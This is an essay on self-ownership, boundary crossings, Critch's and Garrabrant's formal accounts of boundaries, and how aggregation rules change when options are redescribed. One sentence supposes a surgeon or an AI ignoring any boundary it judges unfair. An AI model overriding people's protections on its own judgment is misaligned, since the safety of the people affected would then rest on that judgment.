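Huemer answers that natural law alone can't plausibly fix how much light is too much, so people need a convention. That seems right about lamps, and a village could easily agree on one. But Sobel points out that defenders of self-ownership can't just defer to accepted practice, because the same practice allows governments to tax the rich for the benefit of the poor, which many of those defenders think violates property rights. People who aren't committed to self-ownership can accept a convention more comfortably, and Ann's protection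 then depends on what her neighbors have agreed to call a crossing.

Murray Rothbard's *Law, Property Rights, and Air Pollution* treats law as a set of prohibitions backed by force. Rothbard, a libertarian economist, wanted to define invasion so that crossing a boundary is not enough. One natural way to do this is to require that the crossing also interfere with the owner's use of the property. Radio waves would then not count as an invasion. Gene Callahan, quoted in the blog post *At Some Point It Would Be Nice If Rothbard's Critics Actually Read* (2015), objects that this ignores value subjectivism, the view that things have value only according to each person's own preferences. If an owner hates having radio waves pass through his house, a subjectivist can't easily tell him that they don't interfere with his enjoyment of it.

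Peter Vallentyne, Hillel Steiner and Michael Otsuka, whose proposal Sobel examines, consider a case in which someone putting out a dangerous fire accidentally sends a chip of stone a hundred yards, where it flicks another person's hand. To avoid calling this a violation, they suggest that a theory could excuse boundary crossings that were very unlikely, did only trivial harm, were not reasonably foreseeable, or brought enormous benefits to others. A theory could adopt any combination of these four exceptions.

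Sobel finds a problem with each of them. If a small enough risk violates no right, then nobody can complain about a lottery with a tiny chance of taking their organs, or about Russian roulette played on them with enough empty chambers. Small risks also add up. Suppose the highest permitted risk of death is one in a thousand. If 700 neighbors each expose Ben to a risk of that size, and the risks are independent, he has about an even chance of dying, yet nobody has violated his rights. If trivial harms violate no right, then taking someone's pin violates no right, which means nobody really owns a pin.

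Another weakness of a limit on each act is that its effect depends on how people describe acts. A factory whose yearly production exposes Ben to a one-in-a-hundred risk is far over the limit. If the owner describes the year's work as ten batches, each batch carries a risk of about one in a thousand and none exceeds the limit, even though the factory emits the same smoke. Limiting the total risk that Ben may face would close this loophole, but then, as Sobel notes, whether Ann may light her bonfire would depend on what everyone else has already done.

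Sobel himself suggests a sliding scale, which he also defends in *Self-Ownership and the Conflation Problem*. A crossing that does an amount *N* of harm might need to produce at least 20*N* of good. This explains why someone may borrow a tennis racket without permission to save a life but may not take a kidney for the same purpose. In the earlier example, taking Ann's kidney by force would do her 9 of harm, so it would have to do 180 of good, and Ben gains only 7. Dividing the factory's work into batches no longer helps the owner, because ten crossings that each do a tenth of the harm need the same total good as one.

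Under this scale Ann is no longer decisive over her kidney, and her interest in it is only weighed against other interests. Someone also has to supply the number *N*. If *N* measures only injury, it is close to zero for the stranger in Carla's room. Sobel speaks more broadly of how important it is that nobody infringes on the thing in question. That would allow a high *N* for Carla, but no physical measurement can determine it.

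### Paying for the crossing

Nozick saw that forbidding every small risk would leave people very little freedom. On Sobel's reading, his main answer was to let people cross someone's boundary without permission if they fully compensate that person. Full compensation leaves the person, in their own judgment, no worse off than if nothing had happened. The price of a crossing would then rise with its size, so drivers could pay a small amount into a common fund and be allowed to drive.

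This makes a boundary set the level of welfare to which anyone who crosses it must restore the owner, instead of keeping people out. Suppose Ben can pay Ann in the same units that measure their welfare. If Ann loses her kidney by force, she needs 9 to get back to where she was. Ben gains only 7, so compensating her would leave him worse off. But if she recovers quickly and loses only 5, he can pay her 5 and still be 2 better off. The rule then lets the surgeon operate even though Ann has refused. When such payments are possible, the rule allows exactly those crossings that raise the sum of utilities.

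Nozick didn't want this result, and he offered reasons for limiting the rule. One is fear. If anyone may break your arm for a suitable fee, you will live in fear of it, and it isn't clear who should compensate you for that. Sobel answers that fear alone can't turn a permitted act into a violation. People may also fear falling down a well and getting no help, but libertarians don't conclude that strangers violate their rights by walking past. Nozick also complained that if compensation only covers the victim's loss, the person who crosses the boundary keeps all the profit. Sobel thinks a higher payment would easily fix this.

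Compensation also fails in the cases it was meant to solve. Sobel imagines someone like the late Howard Hughes, who is very rich and so fussy about contaminants that he will accept no payment for breathing slightly dirty air. Such a person could shut down every factory upwind. Replacing his own valuation with an objective measure of welfare would let the factories run, but other people would then decide what is good for him, which Nozick wanted to prevent.

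The fee also depends on how finely a model describes the harm. Suppose a pollutant gives each of a billion people a one-in-a-billion chance of dying. If the outcome is "exposed to the pollutant", a small payment probably satisfies everyone. If the model splits exposure into "exposed and survives" and "exposed and dies", on average one person will have the second outcome, for which no payment is enough. Whether the factory can afford the fee therefore depends on whether the model lists risks or deaths as outcomes.

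### Which neighbor does the harm?

All these replies assume that one person crosses a line and another is harmed. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, rejects that assumption. In his example, a confectioner's noisy machinery disturbs a doctor working next door. Stopping the machines would protect the doctor but harm the confectioner, so Coase calls the problem reciprocal. He replaces the usual question of how to restrain the confectioner with the question of which of the two should be allowed to harm the other, and the aim is to avoid the more serious harm.

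Suppose running the machines is worth 6 to the confectioner. On Coase's approach, they should stop if quiet is worth 9 to the doctor and run if it is worth only 4. On a description based on boundaries, the doctor has the same claim in both cases, because sound enters his rooms in both. On Coase's description, neither person is an invader, and the two want to use the same air in incompatible ways. Both descriptions include the machines, the wall and the noise, but the boundary description uses a quiet room as the baseline for harm, while Coase's compares each person's position with what it could have been.

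Coase's view is persuasive about the noise from the confectioner's machines, partly because the problem would end if either the confectioner or the doctor moved away. It is much less persuasive about kidneys. One could ask whether Ben should be allowed to harm Ann by taking her kidney or Ann should be allowed to harm Ben by keeping it. But Ann would still have her kidney if Ben moved away, whereas Ben would still be ill if Ann did. Her presence doesn't cause his problem, and the kidney he needs exists only because she does.

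Asking what each person would have without the other therefore distinguishes the kidney from the noise without assuming that anyone owns anything. But it doesn't protect bodies enough. Suppose Ben wants to blow up his old house, and the blast would injure Ann next door. If either were absent, the other would have no problem. By this test the explosion is like the noise, but few people would decide whether to allow it by asking how much Ben wants a new house.

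### Counting the survivors

A description that mentions only how many people live also leaves out their bodies. In *The Survival Lottery* (1975), John Harris imagines two dying patients, Y and Z, whom doctors could save if they had the right organs. If the hospital had the organs in stock but the doctors didn't use them, people would say that Y and Z died because the doctors refused to save them. If the hospital had none, people would be reluctant to blame the doctors. Y and Z object that the doctors could still save them both by using the organs of a healthy person, A. Harris's lottery would pick such a person at random, kill them and use their organs.

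Singer, in *Utility and the Survival Lottery* (1977), describes the lottery as a way to minimize the number of deaths in a community, and says that one body might save four or five people. Suppose a village of 1,000 loses eight people a year for lack of organs, and each donor can save four. A lottery that kills two people saves those eight, so a villager's yearly risk of dying, either for lack of an organ or in the lottery, falls from 0.8% to 0.2%. If everyone is equally likely to need an organ and cares only about surviving, everyone prefers the lottery, so the Pareto principle requires it. Singer says that refusing to join would seem imprudent, at least at first glance.

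In one world, A lives while Y and Z die. In a second, the lottery kills A, and Y and Z live. In a third, A dies in a rockfall, and Y and Z recover with organs that the hospital already had. A description by number of survivors assigns 1, 2 and 2 to these worlds. It treats the lottery and the rockfall as the same outcome, so no rule that uses it can rank them differently. Listing the survivors by name doesn't fix this, since Y and Z survive in both. To distinguish the two, the description must include whose organs the surgeons used and how they got them.

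Adding this information doesn't settle whether the lottery is wrong. Y and Z could say that A has done nothing to deserve healthy organs, and that they have as much interest in living as A does. Harris (1978) reports J. G. Hanink's objection that Y and Z can't have A killed without intentionally seeking A's death, whereas a physician can fail to save Y and Z without seeking theirs.

Otsuka builds a similar distinction into his version of self-ownership, as Sobel explains. A person has a very strong right that others not intentionally use them as a means by forcing them to sacrifice life, limb or labor. This right forbids the lottery but allows driving, because drivers gain nothing from particles entering other people's lungs. However, it doesn't rule out Ben's explosion either. Ben foresees that the blast will injure Ann, but her injury doesn't help him get a new house. Sobel concludes that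 defenders of a view with this gap can't claim to take people's ownership of their bodies seriously. Adding weaker protection against side effects might close the gap, but it would again require specifying how large a side effect must be to count.

### Skin and fences in bargaining

The replies so far come from moral and legal theory. Some researchers who study formal models of agents have tried to find boundaries in the world first and then derive people's protection from them. Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 1*, defines a boundary as a layer that separates a living system from its environment, physically or cognitively, and does not depend entirely on that system's own judgment. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard, a firewall and a national border. He thinks whether AI causes human extinction depends heavily on whether such boundaries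 hold. When Jan Kulveit commented that biologists and the neuroscientist Karl Friston had long understood the importance of boundaries, Critch agreed but said the idea had not properly reached economics or game theory.

Critch's proposal concerns bargaining. Game theory often allows a huge number of stable results when people can talk, make commitments or meet repeatedly. Bargaining theories pick one, but the best-known theories depend on what each person gets if the talks fail, called the *disagreement point* or fallback. Utilities don't determine this point, because the standard axioms leave the zero of each person's scale arbitrary.

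Let *u*₁ and *u*₂ be two people's utilities under an agreement, and *d*₁ and *d*₂ their utilities if they fail to agree. Among the agreements that leave neither person worse off than failing to agree, the *Nash bargaining solution* picks the one that maximizes the product (*u*₁ − *d*₁)(*u*₂ − *d*₂).

Suppose Ben and Carla can earn 10 by sharing a market stall, and each cares only about their own share. If neither owns anything, both fall back on 0. When Ben gets *x*, the product of their gains is *x*(10 − *x*), which is largest at 5, so they get 5 each. Now suppose the model includes Ben's ownership of the vegetables inside his fence, which he could sell at his gate for 4 if the talks failed. The product becomes (*x* − 4)(10 − *x*), which is largest at 7, so Ben gets 7 and Carla gets 3. Each receives their fallback plus half of what remains.

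But suppose three quarters of those vegetables grew in the corner of the garden that Carla rents. If the model also includes her tenancy, the fallbacks are 1 and 3, and she gets the larger share.

| What the model records | Fallback for Ben and Carla | Division |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody owns anything | 0 and 0 | 5 and 5 |
| Ben owns what is inside his fence | 4 and 0 | 7 and 3 |
| Carla owns what grew in her corner | 1 and 3 | 4 and 6 |

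The stall, the vegetables and the bargaining rule are the same in every row. Carla does worse under a model that represents fences but not tenancies than under one that represents neither.

The same calculation applies to Coase's neighbors if the doctor can pay the confectioner to stop his machines. Quiet is worth 9 to the doctor and the machines are worth 6 to the confectioner, so stopping them is the better result whoever has the right. If the doctor has a right to quiet, he keeps the whole 9. If the confectioner has a right to make noise, his fallback is 6 and the doctor's is 0, so they split the remaining 3 equally and the doctor pays 7.5. Coase removed the asymmetry from the description of harm, but it returns in the fallback, which somebody has to specify before the two can bargain.

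A boundary must be protected as well as recorded. Suppose Ben can threaten to seize Carla's vegetables if she turns down his offer. Her fallback drops from 3 to 0 and his rises from 1 to 4, so he gets 7 again even though the model describes her tenancy perfectly. Critch notes that Nash acknowledged in 1953 that people's behavior during negotiations can change what happens if the negotiations fail. For Critch, boundaries matter to bargaining because the fallback stays fixed during negotiations if people can safely go home.

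Vladimir Nesov, commenting on Critch's post, suggests there may be a series of fallbacks. If a bargain that respects everyone's boundaries fails, the parties escalate and bargain again behind tighter, less comfortable boundaries. Carla might bargain first as a tenant with a secure corner, then as someone who can keep the vegetables in her shed, and finally as someone who can protect only her own body. Her share depends on which stage the modeler treats as the point of disagreement.

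### A layer between inside and outside

Using boundaries in this way requires a method for finding them. A later part of Critch's series defines them as *directed Markov blankets*. A Markov blanket is a layer between an inside and an outside such that, once someone knows the layer's state, they can learn nothing more about the inside from the outside. In symbols, if *V* is the inside, *B* the layer and *E* the environment, then *P*(*V* | *B*, *E*) = *P*(*V* | *B*). A directed Markov blanket also accounts for the direction of influence, since reading Ann's diary and writing in it are different intrusions.

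Ann's skin is a plausible example. If a model includes the temperature and pressure at every point of her skin, a weather report adds little information about her insides. But X-rays can pass through her skin and affect her insides without changing either quantity, so her skin is a leaky blanket in a model with only those two. Adding the radiation arriving at each point closes the leak. Whether her skin counts as a boundary therefore depends partly on which quantities the model includes. Almost every real layer also leaks a little, so someone has to decide how much leakage to ignore, as with the photons from the lamp.

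Screening off doesn't identify a violation either. If the description of the skin is detailed enough to include a cut, the surgeon's influence on Ann's kidney passes through the skin like any other influence. In *Boundaries vs Frames* (2022), Scott Garrabrant describes maintaining a boundary as keeping the inside independent of the outside, which might be the missing condition. Keeping information in protects privacy, and stopping outside features from controlling the inside protects free will.

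This explains why a scalpel is worse than a lamp, since the surgeon controls far more of what happens inside Ann. But it doesn't fit every case. A letter telling her that her brother has died changes her inner state much more than a stranger's touch would, and nobody would call the letter an invasion. One could reply, as another commenter on Critch's post does, that boundaries need holes to be useful. Ann reads her mail, so letters come in through an opening she keeps for them. The model then has to include which openings she has agreed to. Critch's own example of personal space also relies on agreement, since an employee who wants to hug his boss should ask first.

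### Objects and features

Garrabrant separates two ways of drawing the line between an agent, say Ann, and her environment. One is to sort the world's objects, perhaps atoms, into those that belong to Ann and those that belong to her environment. The other is to factor the set of states. A state specifies the condition of everything at once, and a factorization treats each state as a pair (*a*, *e*), where *a* describes Ann, *e* describes her environment, and every *a* can occur with every *e*. Sorting the objects always yields a factorization, because the states of Ann's objects make up *a* and the states of all the others make up *e*. But many factorizations don't come from any sorting of objects.

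Sorting the two shirts as objects gives only one pair of features, Ann's color and Ben's color. Factoring their four states also allows the pairs that include "same or different", such as the recoding that extended Ann's right to Ben's clothes. If we start from objects, we can reject those pairs because sameness is not an object.

Garrabrant doubts that objects come first. The observer doesn't start with a world already divided into objects, and a division that someone supplies could be wrong. Drawing boundaries around atoms works well enough for countries and bodies, but not for a gene, a meme or an algorithm, or even for a physical organism that its environment is predicting. Suppose an insurer has a computer model of Ben that is good enough to predict his decisions. If Ben's boundary is drawn around atoms, the insurer can run the model on its own computer without touching him, but if it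 is drawn around information, the insurer may be looking inside him.

Garrabrant's earlier work on *finite factored sets*, which are sets of states together with a factorization, was largely a search for the one true factorization beneath all the others. He now thinks people may need several factorizations, with no finer one that includes them all. The shirts are a small example. Four states can't have more than two features with two values each, so nobody can split either "Ann's color and Ben's color" or "Ann's color and same or different" any further. No finer factorization contains both, so an observer who wants to use both has to switch between them.

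Critch replied that he also wants to cover boundaries that don't follow physical objects, such as social ones. He said these are often hard to express in terms of particles but can often be Markov blankets in a more abstract space. He proposed keeping the word "boundary" for both cases, with "boundary part" for a piece of physical space between an inside and an outside, and "boundary factor" for the middle term in a factorization *V* × *B* × *E*. Garrabrant agreed completely. The same theory can then cover both skin and friendship, but their agreement leaves open which abstract space to use. Another commenter thought it entirely possible that a formal theory would allow two equally valid boundaries in the same state of the world.

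In Topos Institute's *Ontological Commitments for Boundaries*, a participant in a 2024 workshop on mathematical boundaries describes a small group that went slowly through a talk they had all heard that morning and found that each of them had been translating its symbols into a different mathematical framework. The participant had hoped to negotiate over what "boundary" and "boundary violation" mean, but the group was still negotiating over the more basic terms "system" and "dynamics". The post proposes fixed definitions of a system, an interface and an interaction for future meetings. It lists "part of the system" among the ideas that still need a definition, and without one, the claim that a kidney is part of Ann can't yet be stated in a formal theory.

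### Fences that should not count

Even a perfect method for detecting boundaries would find some that nobody ought to respect. Critch's examples of boundaries include the continued separation of social groups, which could describe two religious communities that prefer to live apart or a town that keeps a minority out. Suppose Ben's fence encloses land that the whole village used until he fenced it last year, and everything on the land is worth 4. The fence separates inside from outside as well as any other. If the model takes the fence as given, Ben's share of the market stall rises from 5 to 7, so he gains 2 by taking the land.

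Critch suggests three questions for finding a fallback. Is there already a strong physical barrier between the parties? If not, does a social convention protect one? If not, would they have agreed to respect each other's boundaries from behind a veil of ignorance, before knowing which positions they would occupy? These questions make sense as a guide to what people can fall back on, since a strong wall works whether or not it is fair. But their order seems backwards as a guide to what people deserve. Ben's fence is strong enough to satisfy the first question, so we never ask whether the villagers would have agreed to it.

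Asking about agreement first would help, but it would also weaken what makes boundaries attractive. Ann's skin protects her partly because nobody has to decide whether she deserves protection. If a surgeon or an AI may ignore any boundary it judges unfair, the safety of her kidney depends on that judgment. One could treat the body's boundary as fixed and let people argue about fences, which fits most people's intuitions, but that is a moral decision about which layers matter, and it doesn't follow from screening off.

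Judgments made behind the veil also depend on how the outcomes are described. Villagers who don't know which of them will be Ben would probably agree that people should keep what is inside their fences, and that nobody should keep common land by fencing it off. Both principles apply to Ben's fence, and the villagers' verdict depends on whether they are told when he built it.

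## Which aggregation rules survive a change of description

The villagers may change their verdict on Ben's fence when they learn when he built it, because the date is an extra fact. Recoding adds no facts, so it seems reasonable to want a rule that gives the same results after recoding. Such rules exist, but they leave out a lot that villagers would want to consider.

### Translating the ballot

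Cariani and colleagues assume that each voter answers every yes-or-no question without contradiction, so a ballot amounts to choosing one complete outcome. A rule *A* turns the ballots *v*₁, …, *v*ₙ into one complete outcome for the group. A translation *τ* pairs each outcome in the old language with one in the new language, one to one. The rule is *translation invariant* if, for every translation and every set of ballots,

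*A*(*τ*(*v*₁), …, *τ*(*v*ₙ)) = *τ*(*A*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ)).

The village must get the same result whether it translates the ballots before counting them or counts them first and translates the result. Majority voting on separate questions fails this test in the garden vote, because both gardens survive if the village counts first, but Ben loses his if it translates first.

The condition is very demanding because any one-to-one pairing counts as a translation, even one that exchanges two outcomes and leaves the rest alone. Suppose a rule selects an outcome *w*, and no voter chose either *w* or another outcome *x*. Exchanging *w* and *x* changes nobody's ballot, so the rule must still select *w*. But invariance requires the result to change to *x*. To avoid this contradiction, the rule must select some voter's complete ballot. Cariani and colleagues call this a "rolling dictatorship" because it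 need not be the same voter every time.

The argument requires at least *n* + 2 outcomes: up to *n* for the voters' ballots, plus *w* and *x*. Since *k* questions give 2ᵏ outcomes, ten questions are enough for a thousand voters. The garden vote has three voters and four outcomes, one fewer than the argument requires. There, an invariant rule can select the outcome that at least two voters chose or, if all three disagree, the one that nobody chose. In the village, this could mean losing both gardens, although every voter wanted to keep at least one.

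With enough questions, the result of a translation-invariant rule can depend only on which voters cast identical ballots. Suppose Ann and Ben cast identical ballots and Carla dissents, and the same happens in a later vote on different proposals. Some translation turns the earlier ballots into the later ones, so if Ann and Ben's shared ballot won the first vote, their shared ballot must win the later vote too. Cariani and colleagues call a group of voters with identical ballots a sect. They prove that a rule is translation invariant exactly when it selects the ballot of one sect and the selection depends only on how the voters divide into sects. The most natural example is a plurality rule, under which the most common ballot wins and the lowest-numbered voter breaks ties.

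That tie-breaker violates *anonymity*, which requires the result to stay the same if voters exchange ballots. Every invariant rule has this problem when there are enough questions. Suppose all the voters disagree and Ann's ballot wins. If Ann and Ben exchange ballots, everyone still disagrees, so Ann's new ballot, which contains Ben's opinions, must win. The result has changed even though the villagers cast the same set of ballots.

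Cariani and colleagues attribute this to the requirement that the group settle every question. If the group may leave questions open, a rule that returns all the outcomes tied for the most votes is both invariant and anonymous. In the garden vote, this rule returns all three ballots, so the village decides only that at least one garden stays. That result fairly represents what the voters think, but Ann and Ben still need to know whose garden stays.

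### What an invariant rule leaves out

Suppose seven people vote on whether to take or keep each of four gardens. Two want to take all four, one wants to keep all four, and each of the other four wants to keep a different set of three. Four of the seven want to keep any given garden, so separate majority votes would save them all. But "take all four" is the only complete outcome with two votes, so every garden is taken under plurality rule. Allowing the group to leave questions open doesn't help, because there is no tie.

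The five people who want to keep most of the gardens nearly agree, but an invariant rule cannot take this near-agreement into account. Cariani and colleagues prove that an invariant measure of distance must treat every two different outcomes as equally far apart, because how close two outcomes seem depends on which questions we use to describe them. Suppose Carla predicted that neither garden in the original vote would survive, Ben predicted that only Ann's would, and both gardens survived. If we ask whether each garden survived, Carla made two mistakes and Ben made one. If we ask instead whether Ann's garden survived and whether the two gardens were treated equally, each of them made one. The philosopher David Miller used this kind of argument in 1974 against a way of measuring how close false scientific theories are to the truth.

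Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, reaches rolling dictatorships by a different route. He starts from the principle that the group should accept anything that follows from every voter's ballot, even if it isn't on the agenda. Every ballot implies that the right outcome is one somebody chose, so the group must choose one of those outcomes too. When people vote on rankings, the same principle has the odd effect that a compromise everyone ranks second can never win, because the group must also rank it second. The Borda count sometimes ranks such a compromise first, which seems a point in the rule's favor.

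People can also vote strategically under invariant rules. If one of the people who want to keep three gardens pretends to want to keep all four, keeping all four gets two votes and ties with taking all four. According to Cariani and colleagues, when there are enough questions, every invariant rule is either a dictatorship or open to this kind of manipulation. The village can therefore expect people either to argue strategically about the questions or to answer them strategically.

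### Whether some questions are the right ones

Without invariance, whoever sets the agenda has a lot of power. In Dietrich's example, the chair of a central bank wants the board to predict inflation, but only one of its three members expects it. The chair drops that question and asks instead whether the economy will grow and whether growth would bring inflation. The member who expects inflation answers yes to both questions, and the other two each answer yes to a different one. Both statements therefore pass by two votes to one, and together they imply inflation, although no member has changed their mind. The new agenda is more than a recoding, since it also covers growth.

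Preventing such tricks completely means that no change of agenda can reverse any of the group's judgments, including those that merely follow from its answers. Dietrich shows that, on any agenda with more than one question, a rule can meet this condition only if it copies one person or returns the same answers whatever people think.

The alternative is to argue that some questions are the right ones to ask. Some philosophers of science defend measures of closeness to the truth by saying that certain properties are natural kinds, which every theory should take as basic. Cariani and colleagues accept that this position may be viable in metaphysics, but they doubt that it works for collective decisions. They also find it unclear what a debate over the right questions would be about. They recommend invariance for groups that can't settle that debate, but don't demand it everywhere.

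A more modest defense, which doesn't need natural kinds, draws on an argument by the economist Klaus Nehring that Cariani and colleagues discuss. It applies when a problem divides into questions such that a reason bearing on one has no bearing on the others. If people argue from title deeds, Ann's deed bears only on her garden and Ben's only on his, but both bear on whether the two get the same treatment. The village should then ask about the two gardens. But if Ben's only claim is a promise that he would be treated like Ann, the question of same treatment has a reason of its own and the question about Ben's garden does not. This test seems better than an appeal to what is basic in the world, but it requires someone to know the voters' reasons, which a ballot doesn't record.

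One could also keep the questions flexible and adjust the rule. For example, the village could translate every ballot back into answers about the two gardens before counting. The result would no longer depend on the wording, but the rule would again privilege the questions about the two gardens.

Asking people which procedure they prefer may not settle which one to use. Bonnefon's *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox* reports two experiments on whether people would rather vote on a compound statement, such as "*X* and *Y*", or on its parts. Switching between positive and negative wording could reverse their preference, which led to large swings in the collective judgment they endorsed.

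Cariani and colleagues also suggest a limited form of invariance, in which a group keeps part of the language fixed and applies a plurality rule to a set of related questions. The village could vote on Ann's and Ben's gardens as a package with four possible outcomes, and vote on road repairs separately. Recoding within the package would not change the result, but someone would still have to decide which questions belong in the package.

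### Counting copies

People can avoid having to choose questions by ranking complete outcomes. An outcome keeps its place in everyone's ranking whatever features describe it, so changing the description doesn't affect the result of pairwise majority, the Borda count or a sum of utilities. But thirty yes-or-no questions produce more than a billion outcomes, which is too many to rank, so someone has to draw up a shortlist. Under many rules, the result can depend on which outcomes are on it.

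The Borda count is the clearest example of a rule that does not survive a change of description. In the vote on the car park, three of the five villagers wanted to keep Ben's garden, but listing the car park twice, as gravel and as asphalt, made gravel beat the garden by 7 points to 6.

With enough copies, this works against any majority that isn't unanimous. Suppose *m* people prefer option *a*, *l* people prefer option *b*, and the list includes *k* near-copies that everyone places just below *b*. Then *a* scores *m*(*k* + 1) and *b* scores *mk* + *l*(*k* + 1), so *b* wins whenever *l*(*k* + 1) is greater than *m*. If ninety people prefer *a* and ten prefer *b*, nine copies are enough. An AI that drafts the options could cause this by accident by writing ten versions of the same plan.

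If everyone is indifferent between the copies, we could split the points for the places they occupy equally among them. If nobody minds whether the car park is gravel or asphalt, the garden then beats each version by 6 to 4.5, as it should. But copies can still affect a contest between other options. Suppose two villagers rank three options in the order *a*, *c*, *b*, and a third ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*. Options *a* and *c* tie at 4 points. If *b* is listed twice, *c* beats *a* by 7 to 6. The second listing gives an option one more point from each villager who prefers it to *b*, and all three prefer *c* to *b* but only two prefer *a* to *b*.

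The usual defense of such rules is that the number of options between *a* and *b* may indicate how strongly someone prefers one to the other. Peitler and Schlag (2023), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, mention work by Donald Saari and Eric Maskin that lets a comparison depend on this number. The number is a reasonable clue if the list covers the possibilities evenly, but if nine of the options are versions of one car park, it mostly reflects the choices of whoever wrote the list.

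Pairwise majority is unaffected by the copies, but it can produce cycles. Arrow proved more generally that with three or more options, no rule based only on rankings can always produce a complete ranking without cycles, satisfy the Pareto principle, avoid dictatorship, and rank each pair using only people's preferences between those two options. The last condition is called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*.

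### How listing a harm can reduce someone's say

Independence also excludes information that many people would want to use. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) gives an example in which one option is worth 1 to one person and 0 to another, a second option is worth the reverse, and a compromise is worth the same amount to both. It seems sensible for the compromise to win if that amount is close to 1 and lose if it is close to 0. But both people rank the compromise second in either case, so independence requires the collective ranking to be the same in both.

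Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, argue that if comparisons between people must rest on their preferences alone, a rule has to violate independence. To find out how much more Ann likes *x* than *y*, we need to compare both with something else. *Relative utilitarianism* does this by rescaling each person's utilities so that their worst option is worth 0 and their best is worth 1, and then adding them up:

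*r*ᵢ(*x*) = (*u*ᵢ(*x*) − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ).

Here minᵢ and maxᵢ are person *i*'s lowest and highest utilities among the listed options. Suppose the village can repair the lane outside Ann's house (*x*) or the one outside Ben's (*y*). Someone also lists bulldozing Ann's house (*t*), which nobody wants.

| | *x*: Ann's lane | *y*: Ben's lane | *t*: bulldoze Ann's house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's utility | 1 | 0 | −9 |
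| Ben's utility | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Rescaled sum without *t* | 1 | 1 | not listed |
| Rescaled sum with *t* | 1 | 1.9 | 0 |

Without *t*, the two lanes tie. With *t* on the list, Ann's scale runs from −9 to 1, so *y* is worth 0.9 to her and her preference for her own lane counts for only 0.1. Ben's preference still counts for 1, and *y* wins by 1.9 to 1. In general, if the listed harm is worth −*h* to Ann, her preference between the lanes counts for 1/(1 + *h*), so the worse the harm, the less her other preferences count. Listing the harm makes her interest in her house violable, which earlier seemed to be a step toward protecting it. The rule does then rank *t* last, but Ann loses influence over the choice between the lanes.

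The theory does include a weaker form of independence. Dhillon and Mertens mainly remove the part that makes the collective ranking insensitive to how strong people's preferences are, which leaves an axiom about redundant alternatives. An option is redundant if there is a single lottery over the other options that everyone finds exactly as good. The axiom requires that if people change their minds only about redundant options, and those options stay redundant, the ranking of the others stays the same. Brandl plots each option as a point whose coordinates are the utilities it gives to each person. Redundant options add no points that lotteries over the others can't already reach.

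Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, contrast this axiom with Arrow's condition, which treats every other option as irrelevant when comparing two. Tossing a coin to choose the lane is redundant, since it gives Ann and Ben 0.5 each, and listing it changes nobody's scale. But *t* is not redundant, because every lottery over the two lanes gives Ann between 0 and 1, and none is as bad for her as losing her house. The axiom therefore does not apply to adding *t*, and relative utilitarianism satisfies it even though listing *t* changes which lane gets repaired.

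Another safeguard, from Dhillon and Mertens, is to assume that the list is already comprehensive. *Quantifying Inefficiency* (Gonczarowski and Segev, 2024) quotes them as saying that it should include each person's best and worst alternatives from a "universal" set. If the village also lists bulldozing Ben's house, worth −9 to him and 0 to Ann, both people's scales stretch equally and the lanes tie again at 1.9.

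Peitler and Schlag use a story by David Pearce to show why even unavailable harms may belong on the list. Someone must choose between two options for five kindergarten children. The first gives four of them 1,001 toys each but leaves the fifth to die of an illness. The second cures the fifth child but gives the others only 1,000 toys each. If these are the only options on the list, the extra toy wins the rescaled sum by 4 to 1. If the list also includes possibilities in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy takes up only a tiny part of each of their scales, and the cure wins by nearly 5 to 4.

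Listing deaths helps here because it shows how little the four children have at stake. Ann's case is a problem because only her scale includes a catastrophe. So a planner who lists a grave harm to one person should list comparable harms to everyone else. But to know which harms are comparable, the planner has to compare how bad they are for different people, which rescaling was supposed to make unnecessary.

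Peitler and Schlag give separate sets of axioms for rescaling over the available options and for rescaling over all possible ones. If *t* is possible but unavailable, the lanes tie when we rescale over available options, and Ben's lane wins when we rescale over all possible ones. Peitler and Schlag also discuss a theory that lets the planner specify which options are relevant, and warn that without further limits the planner could use it to justify almost any decision.

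Arrow called the 0-to-1 method "extremely unsatisfactory" because adding options that nobody should choose can change its results. Gonczarowski and Segev avoid this by rescaling only over options on the *Pareto frontier*. An option is on the frontier if no other option or lottery would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. Bulldozing Ann's house is not on the frontier, since repairing her lane is better for Ann and no worse for Ben. It therefore doesn't affect her scale, and the lanes tie at 1.

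This repair works only if nobody gains from the harm. Suppose bulldozing the house would open up a view worth 2 to Ben. Then *t* is his favorite option, it lies on the frontier, and Ann's scale again runs from −9 to 1. Ben's scale now runs from 0 to 2, so his lane scores 0.5 for him, and it wins by 1.4 to 1. The method therefore doesn't protect Ann's say from harms that benefit someone, which are the ones people have a motive to propose.

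### Rules and changes compared

In the table below, "yes" means the change can alter how the rule ranks the outcomes that the change leaves in place. Merging two outcomes removes the comparison between them, so the entries for merging cover only the other outcomes. A duplicate is a near-copy that everyone ranks just below the original and values almost as much. For question-by-question majority, merging means dropping a question, adding means asking a new one, and duplicating means asking the same one twice. The entries in that row cover the answers to the other questions, except under recoding, where they cover the whole result.

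The sum of given utilities, maximin and pairwise majority have no "yes" in their rows. Pairwise majority compares each pair of outcomes separately, so the rest of the list doesn't affect the result for that pair, but the results can form a cycle. The other two rules never produce a cycle, because they give each outcome its own score. This requires utilities that are comparable between people and don't depend on the list. Supplying those utilities involves deciding beforehand how Ann's house compares with Ben's view.

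| Rule | Merging | Recoding | Adding | Duplicating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of given utilities | No: the other totals stay the same | No: each outcome keeps its utilities | No: a new option has its own total | No: the copy has its own total |
| Rescaled sum | Yes: averaging *t* with a milder outcome shortens Ann's scale | No: everyone's best and worst stay the same | Yes: listing *t* stretches Ann's scale | Only near a tie: a copy that is someone's new worst stretches their scale slightly |
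| Maximin | No: the other minimums stay the same | No: the same person is worst off in each outcome | No: a new option has its own minimum | No: the copy has its own minimum |
| Pairwise majority | No: the other pairs keep their majorities | No: people's preferences between pairs stay the same | No, but a new option can create a cycle | No: the copy doesn't affect votes on other pairs |
| Borda count | Yes: merging two copies of *b* turns *c*'s lead over *a* into a tie | No: everyone ranks the same list | Yes: new options change the points between old ones | Yes: listing the car park twice turns its 3–2 loss into a 7–6 win |
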